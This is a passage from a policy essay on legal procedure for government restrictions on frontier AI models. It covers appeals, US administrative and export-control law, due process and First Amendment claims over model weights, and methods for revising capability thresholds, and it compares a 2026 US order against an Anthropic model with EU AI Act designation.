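An appeal should go to someone who did not make the decision. The reviewer could have a security clearance and check a few specific things, such as whether testers used the right version of the model and whether an equally capable rival faced the same restriction. The reviewer must also work quickly, because downloadable models could easily catch up with the restricted model during a six-month appeal.

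Commerce Department regulations let companies appeal many decisions to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. It is unclear whether they can appeal a letter signed by the secretary. If they can, Kessler would have had to overrule his boss to grant an appeal.

When officials impose the restriction, they should set a date for reviewing it. At the review, they should have to justify keeping it, using current tests and current rival models, instead of waiting for the developer to prove that circumstances have changed.

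The public needs less detail than the developer. De Mooy asks for prompt notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. She writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the order. She wants officials who miss their reporting duties to notify an inspector general or Congress, and the scheme to lapse if the failures continue.

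### How US courts judge a number

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court asks whether it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts are fairly lenient when they apply this test to numerical lines. One example is the D.C. Circuit's *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* (2001), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to draw several lines along a continuous scale.

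The FCC wanted to relax price limits on local telephone companies wherever they faced enough competition. Competition was hard to measure directly, so the agency counted the switching buildings where rivals had installed their own equipment. For one type of line, a local company got some freedom over prices once rivals had equipment in 15% of the switching buildings in an area, and more freedom at 50%. Long-distance companies, which bought services from the local companies, objected that equipment was a poor measure of competition and that the percentages were arbitrary.

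The court upheld the FCC's rule and let the agency rely on reasonable predictions. It accepted an imperfect measure because the FCC had explained why rivals' investments would restrain prices, and because a full study of every market would have been slow and expensive. The judges asked only whether the percentages fell within a "zone of reasonableness". The FCC could not pick a number "out of thin air", but it had looked at real markets. In one set of data, equipment in about 18% of buildings corresponded to more than 2,000 miles of competing fibre.

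Agencies lose in court when they don't explain how the evidence led them to a number. The Tenth Circuit (2001) sent back an FCC order on subsidies for rural telephone service because it lacked "sufficient reasoning or record evidence". The FCC had started federal support at 135% of the national average cost without showing why that figure would keep rural prices comparable with urban ones. In a dispute over payphone charges, recounted in an opinion on FindLaw, the FCC had calculated one price by subtracting costs from another price. The D.C. Circuit compared this to "subtracting apples from oranges", because the FCC had not explained why prices should follow costs. The FCC changed its method, and the court accepted the new price.

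Under this test, gradual improvement between models would not defeat a threshold. An agency could defend a cyber threshold of 20% on a realistic attack even if 15% or 25% would have worked as well. It would need test results showing what models on either side of it can do, and an explanation of how the attack relates to real harm. It would also have to explain why it restricted one model and not another with the same score, because an unexplained exception for a rival might defeat the threshold.

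### The exemption for export controls

The June order did not have to pass this test. Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts decisions under the act's export-control provisions from most of the APA. Commerce therefore does not have to invite public comment before making a rule, hold a formal hearing, or defend its decision in court as reasonable. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly used private letters to impose licence requirements on American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

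The exemption has two exceptions, both for civil penalties. A company is entitled to a formal hearing only if it disobeys an order and faces a fine. The president must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons. Officials can avoid this duty by writing to individual companies instead, because such letters do not change the regulations. The APA's section on freedom of information still applies, though the 2018 act protects much licensing information from disclosure.

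Lawyers objected to an earlier version of the exemption for decades. According to the National Academies, the 1979 export law was the only major export control statute that protected Commerce from review in this way. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, called the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. ACUS still wanted judges to limit how much their review burdened foreign policy and national security. Congress kept an exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

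Export officials sometimes need to act quickly and protect intelligence, and the exemption also lets Commerce update its thresholds faster than most agencies could. But Congress wrote the exemption for decisions about what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. The June order also led to a shutdown for every American customer, and none of them could ask a court whether Commerce had acted reasonably.

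In March 2025 the State Department tried to widen the APA's own foreign affairs exemption by declaring a broad range of trade and border work to be part of foreign affairs. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that courts would decide how far the exemption extends. The declaration makes little difference to Commerce, which the 2018 act already exempts.

The 2018 act does not cover decisions the NSA Director makes under the executive order. A developer would still struggle to challenge one, because a court could say that a voluntary scheme imposes nothing on anyone.

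### The claims that remain

The exemption does not mention the Constitution, and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to the 1979 export law in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992). The court accepted the exemption but noted that companies could still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

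Anthropic could have argued that Commerce exceeded its powers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick's letter cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section relies on an interagency process, with a period for public comment, to identify the technology. Kessler says the June order had no interagency review. Commerce could reply that the government had identified the technology earlier or that the other rule it cited gave it enough authority.

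The essay also mentions an exception for published software. The exception would help a developer that has put its weights online more than it would help Anthropic, which sells access to its models but does not publish the weights.

Due process is probably a better claim. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking someone's property without a fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

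A developer would first have to show that it had lost property. Ralls owned the wind farms, but courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that a licensing system would need to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. It also finds that equal protection poses only a minimal obstacle to regulation, so a company will rarely win by showing that an equally capable rival is still on sale. A company could instead claim that officials punished it for its views, but it would need evidence that those views caused the decision.

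### Encryption code and model weights

Software developers who challenged export controls in the 1990s had their best results with free-speech arguments. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him two to one. It treated source code as a way for scientists to exchange ideas, and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that they faced no firm deadline in some cases, and that courts could not review their decisions.

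The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the judges could decide. That April, another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but noted that the government can regulate what code does. It sent the case back to be judged under the relaxed rules. An earlier challenger, Philip Karn, had lost in a trial court in 1996. The government let him export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and the judge thought the government was concerned with how the disk worked, not with the ideas on it. The Supreme Court never settled how far the First Amendment protects code.

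Model weights are harder to treat as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on code because of what the code does. On this view, the government can restrict weights that enable dangerous abilities, but it should not excessively burden a tool that people use to express themselves.

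Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them from human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive effective means. The essay accepts that the claim is contestable. The claim's weakness is that an object made from speech need not express anything itself, and no reader can find an author's idea in the billions of numbers that make up a model.

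The argument matters most for developers who publish weights. In June, Anthropic wanted to sell a service rather than publish anything, so a speech claim would have had to concern the model's answers or customers' right to receive them.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and appeals would be much safer in court if judges later decided that weights are speech, and fairer even if they did not.

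### Four ways to revise a line

Any fixed threshold will eventually cover the wrong models. Officials can plan for this in several ways, which differ in how they treat a restricted model and a rival that later matches it.

| Method | Model already restricted | Rival that later reaches the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexing | Freed when the line rises past it | Free if the line has already risen, otherwise restricted |
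| Agency update | Stays restricted until the agency acts, unless the new rule says otherwise | Judged by the rule then in force |
| Expiry date | Freed on the date unless officials renew | Depends on whether the date applies to the model or the level |
| Release once equivalents are available | Freed when officials confirm an equivalent | Restricted before that point, free afterwards |

**Automatic indexing** ties the threshold to something that changes, such as the ability of the best downloadable model. Officials don't have to make a new decision each time, so they cannot delay the change or use it to favour one company. But the index can move the line in the wrong direction. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, adjusted for inflation. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that computing tends to get much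 cheaper. If a training run cost $160 million and the price of computing halved in two years, the same run would cost $80 million and fall outside the law, though the model would be just as capable.

An index can also lower the line, for example to keep up with more efficient training methods. A model that was legal at its launch could then end up above the line without changing. Officials would need to say whether its customers may keep using it.

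**Agency updates** to the threshold allow for judgement but are slow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the usual process of proposing a rule, taking comments and publishing the final version at several months to several years. Most rules then take effect 30 to 60 days later, and White House review can add months. If progress continues at the doubling time AISI estimated, the cyber tasks that the best models can complete would be about 14 times longer at the end of an 18-month update than at the start. Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the process by law.

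Congress should also state explicitly that the agency may redefine the covered models. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that "small electric motors" included those of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, and a court deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. If Congress lets the agency update only a compute figure, the agency may be unable to switch to capability tests.

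Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that limits the agency, for example to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. They also want reviews at predictable intervals. The agency could then correct its line without extending it to ordinary chatbots.

**Expiry dates** make officials justify a restriction again or let it end. A single date should apply to all models at the same level of ability. Suppose officials restrict one company's model for 90 days from 1 January, and a rival's model reaches the same level on 1 March. If each model has its own 90 days, the first restriction ends on 1 April and the second on 30 May. If the purpose is to give defenders 90 days to patch their systems, both restrictions should end on 1 April, because defenders will have had that time. If defenders need longer, officials should renew the restriction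 for both models.

**Release once equivalents are available** means that a restriction ends when it no longer keeps an ability out of reach. This could happen soon after officials impose the restriction. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*), less than five weeks after the order against Fable 5. A developer should be able to request a test of whether such a model matches the restricted one, and officials should have to answer by a fixed date. Otherwise, they could keep a pointless restriction in place by never running the test.

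Officials can combine these methods. For example, a restriction could apply to every company at the same capability level and last 90 days, or end earlier if a downloadable model catches up. The agency would update the level once a year.

### The steps applied to two lines

The table applies the steps to the order of 12 June 2026 and to the European Commission's process for designating a model as carrying systemic risk under the AI Act. The EU column describes the law as written.

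| Step | June 2026 order | EU designation |
|---|---|---|
| Published category and standard of proof | Unmet: no level of ability published | Partly met: compute line and criteria are public, but the weight of each criterion is not |
| Notice and reasons | Partly met: a letter named a type of risk but gave no supporting facts | Met: EU law requires reasons |
| Deadline and default | Unmet: no end date reported, and the restriction stayed until Commerce lifted it | Unmet: no deadline for answering a developer's objections |
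| Appeal | Unknown: unclear whether the internal appeal applied, and court review was very limited | Met: the EU's courts can annul a decision |
| Date for review | Unmet: Commerce chose when to look again | Partly met: a developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons |
| Same rule for equal rivals | Unmet if Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is right, otherwise unknown | Met in the text, unknown in practice |

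The EU's procedure can be slower because a designated model stays on sale. An order that takes a product away needs a much faster appeal. Commerce could have taken several of the steps on 12 June without delaying its order. In the same letter, it could have named the ability that worried officials, summarised the unclassified evidence, set an end date and told Anthropic who would hear an appeal.
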